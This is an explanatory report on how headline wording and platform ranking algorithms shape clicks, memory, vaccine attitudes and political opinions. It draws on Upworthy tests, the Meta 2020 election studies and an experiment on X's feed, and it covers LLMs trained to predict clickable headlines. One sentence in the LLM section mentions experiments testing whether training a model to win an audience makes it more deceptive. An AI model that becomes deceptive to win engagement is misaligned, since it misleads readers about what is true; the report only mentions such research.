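Words associated with sadness increased clicks on headlines, while words associated with joy or fear reduced them. The result for anger was inconclusive, so these findings do not support the idea that anger drives online engagement in general. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private but share in public, where they also consider how they look to others, so anger and fear may matter more for sharing. If so, a newspaper that tests headlines for clicks and a platform that ranks posts by predicted replies could favour different emotions in the same story.

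*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, a later analysis of 43,932 headlines and 164 million views from the archive, found larger effects when headlines mentioned social groups. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, language that drew attention to group identities by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%. The combined increase is close to the sum of the separate ones, so neither kind of language seems to strengthen the other. Negativity about out-groups (groups the reader does not belong to) raised the click rate by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own groups.

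An increase of 14.1% on the average click rate is about 20 more clicks per 10,000 views. That could matter to a site with millions of visitors, and it gives publishers a reason to run headlines that disparage other groups. The archive cannot show whether such headlines make readers more hostile. It also does not record who clicked, so researchers must make an assumption about who Upworthy's readers were to decide which groups count as out-groups.

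Some features that won clicks look harmless or even useful. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, cite a 2026 study by Peters and colleagues in which numerals in Upworthy headlines raised click-through by 5.2%. The study also links numerals to better memory. Headlines phrased as questions, a familiar form of clickbait, lost clicks. The earlier calculation about choosing the most clickable version depends on the correlation between click appeal and accuracy, which could therefore be positive for some features and negative for others. Nobody has measured that correlation in this archive, which has no accuracy ratings.

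### How far the Upworthy results can be trusted

Upworthy randomly assigned visitors to headlines, but its editors chose the wording. An editor who wrote a more negative version usually changed other things too, and those changes may explain some of the effect that Robertson and colleagues attribute to negative words. The researchers adjusted for length and complexity, and the result held with two other word lists.

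Random assignment may also have failed for part of the period. In 2023 a researcher noticed that some tests had shown one version far more often than another. Matias (2024) reports that the archive's team traced the problem to tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, about 22% of the total. The likely cause was a cache, a system that stores copies of pages to cope with surges in traffic. It probably served everyone the same version until the stored copy expired, then moved on to the next, instead of giving each visitor a random version. Versions shown at different times of day would have had different audiences, so a difference in clicks might have been due to the audience rather than the headline.

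The archive team asked the researchers who had published causal findings to repeat their analyses without those tests. None of the findings changed materially, and those of Robertson and colleagues were nearly identical. The team could not prove that the cache caused the problem, but it now advises against using tests from that period for causal research.

It is harder to know how well the findings apply to other publishers and to the present. All the tests come from one English-language site, most of whose readers arrived from social media. Its methods also became less effective, since headlines published later in the period received fewer clicks. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning* (Munger, Luca and colleagues, 2020) attributes part of the site's decline to a change at Facebook. In November 2013 Facebook started demoting stories that people quickly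 left, and within a year Upworthy's monthly visitors had fallen from more than 80 million to 20 million. A style that wins clicks can therefore stop working when readers get used to it or a platform changes its ranking.

### What misleading headlines do to memory

At Upworthy's average click rate, a headline appeared about 72 times for every click. Its effect on belief therefore includes both what many people take from the headline alone and how it changes the understanding of the few who read on.

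Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, studied people who read the whole article. In the first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 Australian undergraduates read invented news stories. One story reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen substantially in the long term. Some students saw it under the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" and others under "Number of Burglaries Going Up". Both headlines were true, but the second emphasised the minor point. Students who had read misleading headlines scored 46% on a quiz afterwards, while the rest scored 58%.

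The headlines impaired the students' memory of the factual stories more than their reasoning about them. StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), quoting an account in the New Yorker, explains that the students noticed the mismatch between headline and story and corrected for it when drawing conclusions. Pacific Standard reports that headlines had no effect on memory of the opinion pieces. Ecker and colleagues did find effects on readers' inferences overall, so these presumably came from the opinion pieces, where the mismatch may have been harder to spot.

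In a second experiment, 47 students read about a crime and saw a photograph of someone involved. When the headline was about the culprit and the photograph showed the victim, they rated the victim's face less favourably. Ecker and colleagues argue that a headline shapes how readers interpret what follows, and that readers then struggle to update their first impression. Both samples were small, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

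Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane (2022), in *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, ran two experiments, with 629 and 1,674 people. They compared accurate headlines with exaggerated ones and clickbait questions, showing some participants only the headline and others the full article. People who read the full article under an accurate headline recognised and understood the most. The researchers concluded that correct information in the article probably cannot fully make up for a clickbait headline.

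Munger and colleagues got a different result when they randomly assigned people to read the same report on US employment figures under a plain or an emotional headline. According to a 2019 draft of the paper, one plain headline was "Trump economic policies working", and its clickbait version was "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" The researchers ran the experiment on workers from an online marketplace and on people who had clicked on an eye-catching Facebook advertisement, a group likely to be susceptible to clickbait. They found no effect in either group on affective polarisation, how much people remembered or their trust in the media.

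The most likely explanation for the difference is that Munger and colleagues changed the headline's tone but not its main claim. The burglary headline gave readers a wrong idea of the story's main point, while the clickbait about Trump's policies made the same claim as the plain version. If this explanation is right, whether a headline misleads readers depends more on how accurately it describes the story than on how sensational it is. Both experiments tested only one or a few articles at a time, and Munger and colleagues suggest that clickbait may have more political effect by changing which stories people read, or how many.

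Repetition could add to the effect of a headline that wins its test and is then shown widely. People tend to rate both true and false headlines as more accurate if they have seen them before. In two experiments, *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found this effect among people who had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but not among those who had first rated how truthful they were. Someone scrolling through a feed for something interesting is probably closer to the first group.

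Headlines can also change beliefs about other people. In *Misusing Polls in the Media*, Hillygus describes two experiments on stories that use dubious survey questions to show how little the public knows. Participants who saw these stories came to overestimate Americans' ignorance.

### True stories that mislead: vaccines on Facebook

Laboratory experiments measure how a headline affects the people who see it. To estimate its effect on a population, researchers also need to know how many people saw it. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined both measures for stories about COVID-19 vaccines.

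They first ran experiments, with 18,725 participants in total, to measure how much seeing vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the results to 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook. Finally, they multiplied the estimated effect of each story by its exposure and added up the results:

average effect on all users = Σ (share of users who saw the story × change in intention among those who saw it)

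Suppose a false story lowers the intention to get vaccinated by 2 percentage points among people who see it, but only 1% of users see it. Its average effect across all users is 0.02 points. If a true but misleading story lowers intentions by only 0.5 points but reaches 20% of users, its average effect is 0.10 points, so it does five times as much harm overall.

Something similar happened on a larger scale on Facebook, where posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. The most widely seen vaccine-sceptical story was a Chicago Tribune article whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The headline was true, but it suggested that the vaccine had killed him, when nobody had yet established the cause. More than 50 million people saw it on Facebook, over six times the views of all flagged content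 combined, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes the researchers' conclusion that unflagged content encouraging scepticism had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation. They estimate that vaccination intentions among Facebook's 233 million US users would have been 2.3 percentage points higher without the unflagged content. Dividing by 46 gives about 0.05 points for the flagged posts. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the researchers equate the 2.3 points with about 3 million more vaccinated Americans. Since 2.3% of 233 million is 5.4 million, they must have assumed that a little over half of the extra intentions would have led to a vaccination.

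The comparison between flagged and unflagged content is more reliable than the 2.3-point total, because an error that changed all the persuasion estimates by the same proportion would alter the total but not the ratio of 46. The total also depends on how long the effects last. If people forgot the Tribune headline within a week, a measurement taken straight after they saw it would overstate its influence on a decision made months later. But the data covered only links, not videos, photographs or text posts, so the full effect of sceptical content could be larger.

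Surveys that measure how well people tell true claims from false ones would mostly miss this kind of effect. Garrett's finding that social media use was not significantly linked to that ability is therefore compatible with the vaccine result, because someone could recognise the Tribune headline as true and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Moderation has the same gap, because a platform that removes only false posts would have left up the story with the largest audience.

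Allen and colleagues did not test why the Tribune story spread. Facebook's ranking may have promoted it because people were likely to react to it, but users also share alarming news without an algorithm's help. The researchers also did not test how a more careful headline on the same article would have changed its reach or its effect. Their method could answer that question by multiplying the story's audience by its effect on each person. For example, if a headline doubles the audience but halves the misleading impression it leaves on each person, the total effect is unchanged.

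### Headlines that language models write or choose

Writing 25 headlines used to take an editor some effort, and testing them took readers' attention. An LLM can write hundreds and predict which will get the most clicks before anyone sees them. If click appeal and accuracy are negatively correlated, choosing from a larger pool makes the winning headline less accurate, as the earlier calculation showed.

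AI assistance made little difference to which headlines won tests by Chartbeat's customers in the first half of 2025. Chartbeat reports that AI-assisted headlines won 27% of the tests that included them, against 26% for the other headlines in the same tests. Newer models that learn from click data could do better.

Jung and An trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, on Upworthy tests from before October 2014, then tested it on 2,892 pairs of headlines from later tests. They left out the period with the suspected randomisation fault. Each pair had a clear winner, and the model had to pick the headline with the higher click rate. Before this training, when asked which headline it would click on, the model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The best existing training method they tried raised this to 86.5%. Opus 5.5, a much larger commercial model that they did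 not train on the clicks, was right 72.1% of the time.

In one pair, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%, while the alternative, which named Batman and said he had post-traumatic stress disorder, got 0.27%. The trained model correctly chose the vaguer headline, while Opus and the untrained model chose the more informative one. Jung and An selected this pair because the other models got it wrong, so it does not prove that vague headlines usually get more clicks, but it does show that a model can become better at predicting clicks by preferring a less informative headline.

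The untrained model also favoured headlines with question marks, although questions reduced clicks. Training on the click data corrected this. The 86.5% figure applies only to pairs of headlines with a clear difference, and about two thirds of the later tests contained such a pair. When the trained model had to choose the best of all the headlines tested for a story, about four on average, it was right 46% of the time.

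An LLM's predictions of click rates are too unreliable to replace live testing, but they could give a bandit algorithm a useful start. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng's *LOLA* (2024) uses them this way, so that the algorithm wastes fewer views on weak headlines. On the Upworthy data, it outperformed both a bandit alone and an LLM alone.

A more ambitious idea is to replace the test audience with an LLM. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, asked an LLM to estimate how often a typical Facebook user of the period would click on Upworthy headlines. They used 417 tests that compared headlines phrased as questions with headlines that were not. Among real readers, question headlines lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The LLM's estimates also showed a drop, but of only 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect.

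The researchers then used human results to correct the model's predictions. Their two best corrections gave drops of 0.079 and 0.072 points. These were statistically compatible with the real effect but only about two thirds of its size. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model well behind current ones, so a newer model might come closer. But Jung and An found that Opus 5.5 also recovered less than half of the penalty for question marks. Persson and colleagues conclude that new kinds of headline still need testing on people, because a correction that worked on past tests may fail on a kind the model has not seen.

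Another approach is to make headlines more appealing while explicitly discouraging clickbait. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) treats clickbait as an exaggerated version of ordinary journalistic technique. In their scheme, a headline can leave out a detail to arouse curiosity, but it becomes clickbait if it withholds the main fact.

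Their system uses two smaller models to guide an LLM as it rewrites a headline word by word. One estimates whether the unfinished headline is turning into clickbait, and the other whether it has the desired kind of appeal. The system adjusts the probability of each possible next word accordingly:

P(next word, given the desired style) ∝ P(next word) × P(desired style, given the headline so far and that word)

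An editor can move the headline along a scale from neutral to highly engaging by changing how much weight each guide gets. The guides were trained on Reuters headlines and clickbait versions written by an LLM, so they contain no information about what readers click on. They also measure style more directly than truth. A dull but false headline might score well on the clickbait measure, and an editor would have to check it against the article separately to catch the error.

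Publishers do not always control the final wording of their headlines. *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (Columbia Journalism Review, April 2026) reported that Google tested LLM-written headlines in its search results in early 2026. In one case, Google replaced "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible", a headline from the technology site The Verge, with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google described this as a small experiment in matching titles to people's searches and said it had no plans to introduce the feature generally.

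AI headlines were already a regular feature of Google Discover, the personalised news feed in Google's smartphone app, where Google put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a PCMag article that reported the opposite. Google has not said it chose this wording to increase clicks, and the mistake could simply be a bad summary. Anyone who read only the headline would have got the central fact wrong, and the burglary experiment suggests that some people who opened the article would have remembered it less well.

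Jung and An, Ye and colleagues, and Persson and colleagues all measured or predicted clicks, but none of them asked readers what they believed after seeing a headline. Jung and An cite one study that came closer to measuring belief. In it, Feroz and Kunst (2026) found that LLM interventions made news more acceptable to people on the other political side, though the benefit was smaller than simulated readers had suggested. Separate experiments on language models test whether training a model to win an audience also makes it more deceptive.

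A newspaper could measure factual belief at modest cost by asking some visitors one question after they see a test headline, whether or not they click. If 50% of people who saw one headline knew what the council had decided, and 55% of those who saw another did, about 1,600 answers per headline would give the newspaper an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between click rates of 1% and 1.5% with the same reliability takes about 7,700 views per headline. People who answer the question may differ from those who ignore it, but the newspaper would at least find out when its most-clicked headline also misled the most people.

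## Experiments that turn platforms' ranking features on or off

Headline experiments measure how people respond to a few words they have just read, so to measure the effects of weeks of ranked feeds, researchers have to change the feeds. The largest experiments of this kind switched off parts of the ranking on Facebook and Instagram, which changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. A later experiment on X also switched the algorithm on, and some opinions changed.

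### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics to run experiments around the US presidential election of 3 November 2020. Nearly 200,000 people volunteered after seeing invitations in their feeds, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that these volunteers were 1.3% of the people who saw an invitation.

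Three of the experiments each changed one feature of the feed for three months and compared the results with a control group on the normal ranking:

- Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave people a chronological feed. About 23,000 Facebook users took part, and the team ran a parallel test on Instagram.
- Guess and colleagues also removed all reshared posts from the feeds of another group of Facebook users, drawn from the same pool of volunteers.
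- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of everything posted by friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side.

The table shows the average share of Facebook posts from sources on the participant's own side and on the other side. The remaining posts came from sources without a clear leaning. The figures for the chronological and no-reshares feeds are from Iyer, and the other figures are from Nyhan and colleagues.

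| Feed | Own side | Other side | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | Posts from untrustworthy sources up by more than two thirds, uncivil posts down by almost half |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | Less political news, fewer posts from untrustworthy sources |
| Fewer like-minded posts | 36.2% | 27.9% | Uncivil posts down from 3.15% to 2.81%, posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation down from 0.76% to 0.55% |

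None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarisation. The chronological feed also had no detectable effect on issue polarisation, turnout or knowledge of the election. Removing reshares did not detectably change people's trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate or judgements of whether factual claims were accurate.

In the experiment on reshares, participants who saw none knew less about recent news than the control group, although the difference was no longer clear once the researchers weighted the sample to represent Facebook users. Reshares spread reliable political news as well as unreliable stories, so removing them could leave people less informed.

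Nyhan and colleagues give the most precise limits on the size of effect the experiments could have missed. They preregistered eight main outcomes, including belief in false claims, and could rule out an effect of 0.12 s.d. or more on any of them. If warmth towards the parties has a standard deviation of 30 degrees, 0.12 s.d. is 3.6 degrees. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero. The eighth, 0.056 s.d., was for how consistently people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology. People who saw fewer like-minded posts were slightly more consistent, the opposite of what people who worry about echo chambers would usually expect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

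### Why attitudes may not have moved

Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's Facebook feed, and news made up 6.7%. Participants in the control group saw 267 posts on a typical day. At the median rate, about 18 of those would be political, perhaps ten of them from like-minded sources. Cutting those ten by a third would remove only about three posts a day. Participants in the treatment group also saw just 0.6 fewer posts a day from repeat spreaders of misinformation, so a large change in their belief in false claims would be surprising.

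The chronological feed was a larger change, but people could partly avoid it. They spent much less time on the platforms, and Iyer reports that time rose by 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube, which both have their own ranking algorithms. Participants' friends also still used ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends read and passed on. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) argues that this makes its effects too diffuse to detect easily.

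The main limitation is that the participants already used Facebook or Instagram. If ranking had changed their views in earlier years, three months without it might not change them back. Nyhan and colleagues, who for ethical reasons tested only a reduction in like-minded posts, warn that an increase could polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them. They found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, but that comparison would not show how the first months on the platform affect people. A researcher quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business accepts that social media may have created polarisation in the past but doubts that regulating it now would reverse much of it.

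The results also depend on when the experiments were run. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, so the comparison made on Instagram in 2020 no longer describes the choice its users face.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Meta changed Facebook's ranking while the experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 emergency "break-glass" changes, which Meta designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. As a result, the control group used by Guess and colleagues spent part of the experiment on a version of the algorithm meant to show less of this news than usual. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes.

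This affects how to read one of their best-known findings, that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. Using a separate dataset of links on Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that 40.9% difference, and that readers could wrongly infer that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation.

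A rough calculation suggests that without the emergency changes, Facebook's normal algorithm would still have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, a smaller gap than the published one. This assumes that the changes cut the untrustworthy share by 24% and were in place from election day onwards, or 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they were in place for all 91 days, the gap would shrink to 22%. However, the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently, and the dates of most of the changes are not public. Bagchi and colleagues also note that false claims about the election may have surged after the vote, in which case the changes did more than the 24% suggests.

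Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this caveat insufficient because the control condition itself changed partway through. Project members have also responded to a broader accusation that Meta had too much control over the research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agree that companies have too much power over data access but strongly reject the claim that they let Meta control how the studies coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that the researchers relied on Meta's own classifiers, which makes the findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

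Under the project's terms, the academics had the final say on the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

The emergency changes cast less doubt on the null results on attitudes. They probably widened the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, which should have made any effect on factual beliefs easier to find. But they could have hidden an effect on polarisation if they also made the control group's feed less inflammatory than usual. This is less of a problem for the like-minded experiment because both of its groups had ranked feeds.

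### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All three Meta experiments took away something users were used to. In 2023, X let users choose between a "For you" feed, ranked by its algorithm, and a chronological "Following" feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used that choice to test the effects of switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one and the reverse, without X's involvement.

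The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 76% were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, between July and September. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

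This gives two experiments, one on the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed and one on the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed. The table shows where each group ended up.

| Outcome | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to algorithmic | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
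| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Does not view Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the priority given to issues Republicans favour, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points, and the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points. The share with a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, fell by 7.4 points. An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

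These estimates are uncertain because relatively few people had started on the chronological feed. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump question and 0.04 to 0.21 s.d. for the index, so the true effects could be very small or nearly twice as large as the estimates. Gauthier and colleagues built the index partly to avoid relying on whichever questions gave striking results. The sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably, but Republicans and independents seem to account for the change, while Democrats' views barely changed.

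Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. This was the larger of the two experiments, so a lack of data does not explain the result. The published estimate for the index is 0.017 s.d., and its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a reversal of 0.12 s.d. would have shown up clearly. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, results this far apart would occur less than 1% of the time.

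Turning X's algorithm on or off did not affect partisanship or affective polarisation. The estimate for turning it on was −0.004 s.d., and an effect much larger than 0.04 in either direction is unlikely. The experiments on Meta's platforms also found no effect on affective polarisation. Turning the algorithm on had a different effect from turning it off only for views on policy and current events, which Gauthier and colleagues suggest are less rigid than party loyalties.

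### Two explanations for the asymmetry

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. It shows users posts by strangers, and users follow some of these strangers. When those users later switch to the chronological feed, they still see posts from the accounts they found through the algorithm.

People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, by 0.17 standard deviations, and conservative political activists in particular, by 0.18. They did not become more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. If they had then switched back to the chronological feed after the seven weeks, conservative accounts would have supplied 9 percentage points more of their posts than they did for people who had stayed on that feed throughout. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before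 the experiment.

The final opinions fit too, because on all three questions in the table, the three groups with recent experience of the algorithm ended up close together and apart from the group that stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues add that experiments in which people deactivated Facebook, and so lost the accounts they followed as well as the ranking, have had some political effects. One in 2018 reduced polarisation. Another, before the 2020 election, reduced reported support for Trump, but by too little to meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

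Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users. Someone who turns off an algorithm in the settings may care more about controlling what they read, and may also react more strongly when a researcher turns it back on. Random assignment does not rule out this explanation, because Gauthier and colleagues randomised the feed people moved to, not the one they started on.

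The researchers tested in two ways whether demographic differences between the groups caused the asymmetry. When they reweighted each group to match the other's age, education and other characteristics, the asymmetry remained. They also predicted each person's starting feed from those characteristics, and the prediction did not help to explain who responded to the algorithm. Both results count against a demographic explanation. But the two groups were demographically similar to begin with, so reweighting could not change much. Their average ages were 51.6 and 50.1, and 63% of chronological users had a college education against 56% of the rest. Reweighting also reveals little about unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, and the researchers accept that unmeasured differences may contribute.

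Other details fit their account less well. The algorithmic feed was the default, so many people who had chosen the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before. If its effects last, some of those people should already have shown them. Long exposure would be expected to produce the highest score on the study's measure of following conservative accounts, but people who had been on the algorithmic feed all along scored 9.8%, between the 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed and the 11.7% of those who had used the algorithmic feed for only seven weeks. The data on followed accounts are also limited, covering 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed.

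Opinions may also persist by themselves. Someone persuaded last year that the investigations were unfair may still think so, regardless of which accounts they follow now. Switching the ranking feature on changed both the accounts people followed and their opinions, but the researchers did not randomise which accounts people followed, so they cannot say whether one change caused the other.

According to Nature Asia, the publisher's regional site, the effects last even after people stop using the algorithm. The study's design can't show this, because no group had the algorithm switched on and then off again. To separate the explanations, researchers could switch chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks, return them to the chronological feed, and restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half. If opinions drifted back only in that half, the followed accounts would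 be responsible. If the changes in opinion lasted in both halves, persuasion would be enough to explain the persistence. If they faded in both, the effect would not outlast the algorithm, and differences between the people who choose each feed would become the more likely explanation.

### Engagement ranking or X in particular

The experiment compared a chronological feed with X's algorithm as it ran in the summer of 2023, and that algorithm did more than predict engagement. For example, the 2023 code boosted paying subscribers, which alone could have made the feed more conservative if subscribers leaned to the right. The experiment took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues say that such effects depend on the owner's preferences.

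To see what the algorithm promoted, they collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see on each feed.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets, all | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
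| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts from news outlets appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, after adjustment for differences between users. Engagement ranking seems to explain much of this pattern, since posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Activists on both sides gained, while news outlets on both sides lost more than half their share. An owner who only wanted to help conservatives would have no obvious reason to demote conservative news.

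The algorithm favoured conservative posts overall, making them about 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common, although liberal posts remained about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks conservative posts happened to be more engaging at that time and place. An audit of Twitter's algorithm from before Musk's purchase supports this view, as it also found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) supports it too, tracing the gap between X's feed and its users' stated values to engagement itself. Deliberate choices at X could also have contributed.

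It is also unclear whether the extra conservative posts caused the change in opinion. The conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, but their views hardly changed. Republicans and independents did change their views, although the conservative share in their feeds rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. They may have been more willing to accept what they saw. They also saw more posts from activists on their own side and far fewer from news outlets, and either change could matter more than the overall balance of left and right.

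Researchers can test ranking without relying on a platform's owner by building the ranking themselves. Brady and colleagues did this over eight weeks around the 2024 US election on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds, including one ranked by predicted engagement and one in chronological order. Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

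Users of the engagement-ranked feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people considered toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change. Northwestern University reports effects on perceptions of other people, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the change in policy views found on X.

Engagement ranking made politics angrier on Bluesky, where users lean left and Musk does not control the feeds. On Facebook, the normal ranked feed likewise contained far more uncivil posts than the chronological one. Engagement ranking in general therefore seems to promote hostile content. There is no similar evidence from other platforms for the conservative direction of the effect on X. That direction probably depends on who was posting, who was reading and what else the company had put into the algorithm.

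### What an opt-out feed can achieve

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This version does not have to be the default or chronological. A platform could comply by showing everyone the same list of most-clicked posts, which would still be ranked by engagement.

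The X experiment suggests that the option of a chronological feed protects people who already use it, since they are the ones whose opinions moved when they lost it. If X had abolished its chronological feed in 2023 and everyone using it had responded as the participants did, the share of all active users who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points (24% of 5.5 points).

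Opting out of X's algorithmic feed does not seem to undo its political effects within seven weeks. It does give users more news, because news outlets supplied more than twice as large a share of posts in the chronological feed as in the algorithmic one. Users may want that whether or not it changes their opinions, and a law can reasonably give them the choice for its own sake. But regulators should not expect an opt-out button to reverse the political effects of past ranking. If those effects last because of the accounts users follow, it would help more to show users which accounts they found through recommendations and let them unfollow all of those accounts at once.

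A chronological feed also has drawbacks. On Facebook it exposed people to more untrustworthy content, even if Meta's emergency changes exaggerated the difference. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook’s and Instagram’s* argues that it is not a reasonable alternative for Facebook, which would have to show every post from every group a person has joined, with no penalty for people who post constantly. Chronological order works better on X, where users mostly follow individual accounts, but it still favours whoever posts most often. If one person opts out of the ranked feed, writers and publishers still have the same incentive to produce what it promotes.

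The default feed for new users may matter more than the ability to opt out, but how much more depends on what causes the asymmetry, which is still unresolved. If the algorithm shapes opinion by introducing people to accounts they go on following, starting everyone on a chronological feed would prevent much of the effect. If the algorithm strongly affects only people who seek out a chronological feed, changing the default would do little for most users. Neither Meta's experiments nor the one on X tested people who were new to a platform. A platform could settle the question by randomly assigning the default feed for new accounts and surveying the users a year later.

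## Experiments that change what the ranking rewards

A chronological feed stops ranking posts by engagement but does not rank them by anything better. Researchers have also kept the ranked feed and changed what it rewards, for instance by moving hostile posts down or adding reliable news. Some of these changes made people slightly less hostile to the other party, an effect researchers have not detected with a chronological feed. The largest of these experiments also tested people's knowledge of the news and found no improvement.

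### Reordering a feed without the platform's help

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how to reorder a feed with a browser extension, an add-on that can change web pages as they load, as an ad blocker does. When a participant opens X, the company's servers send a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears on screen and passes it to the researchers' server, which scores the posts and sends back a new order. The browser then displays the posts in that order, as if it came from X.

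In the researchers' own experiment, this added about three seconds when the feed first loaded. Later batches load in the background while the participant scrolls, so people rarely notice any further delay. The control group's feed needs the same delay, because otherwise the slower feed could explain a difference between the groups.

The extension can easily move a post down by holding it back and inserting it again later. Moving posts up is harder because the extension receives only the posts that X has already selected, so researchers have to bring in extra ones from elsewhere, such as other participants' feeds.

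The method misses much of what a real change to the ranking would do. It works in a desktop browser, while most social media use happens on phones. Like the experiments that switched ranking on or off, it also misses how other users and authors would respond if everyone's feed changed.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

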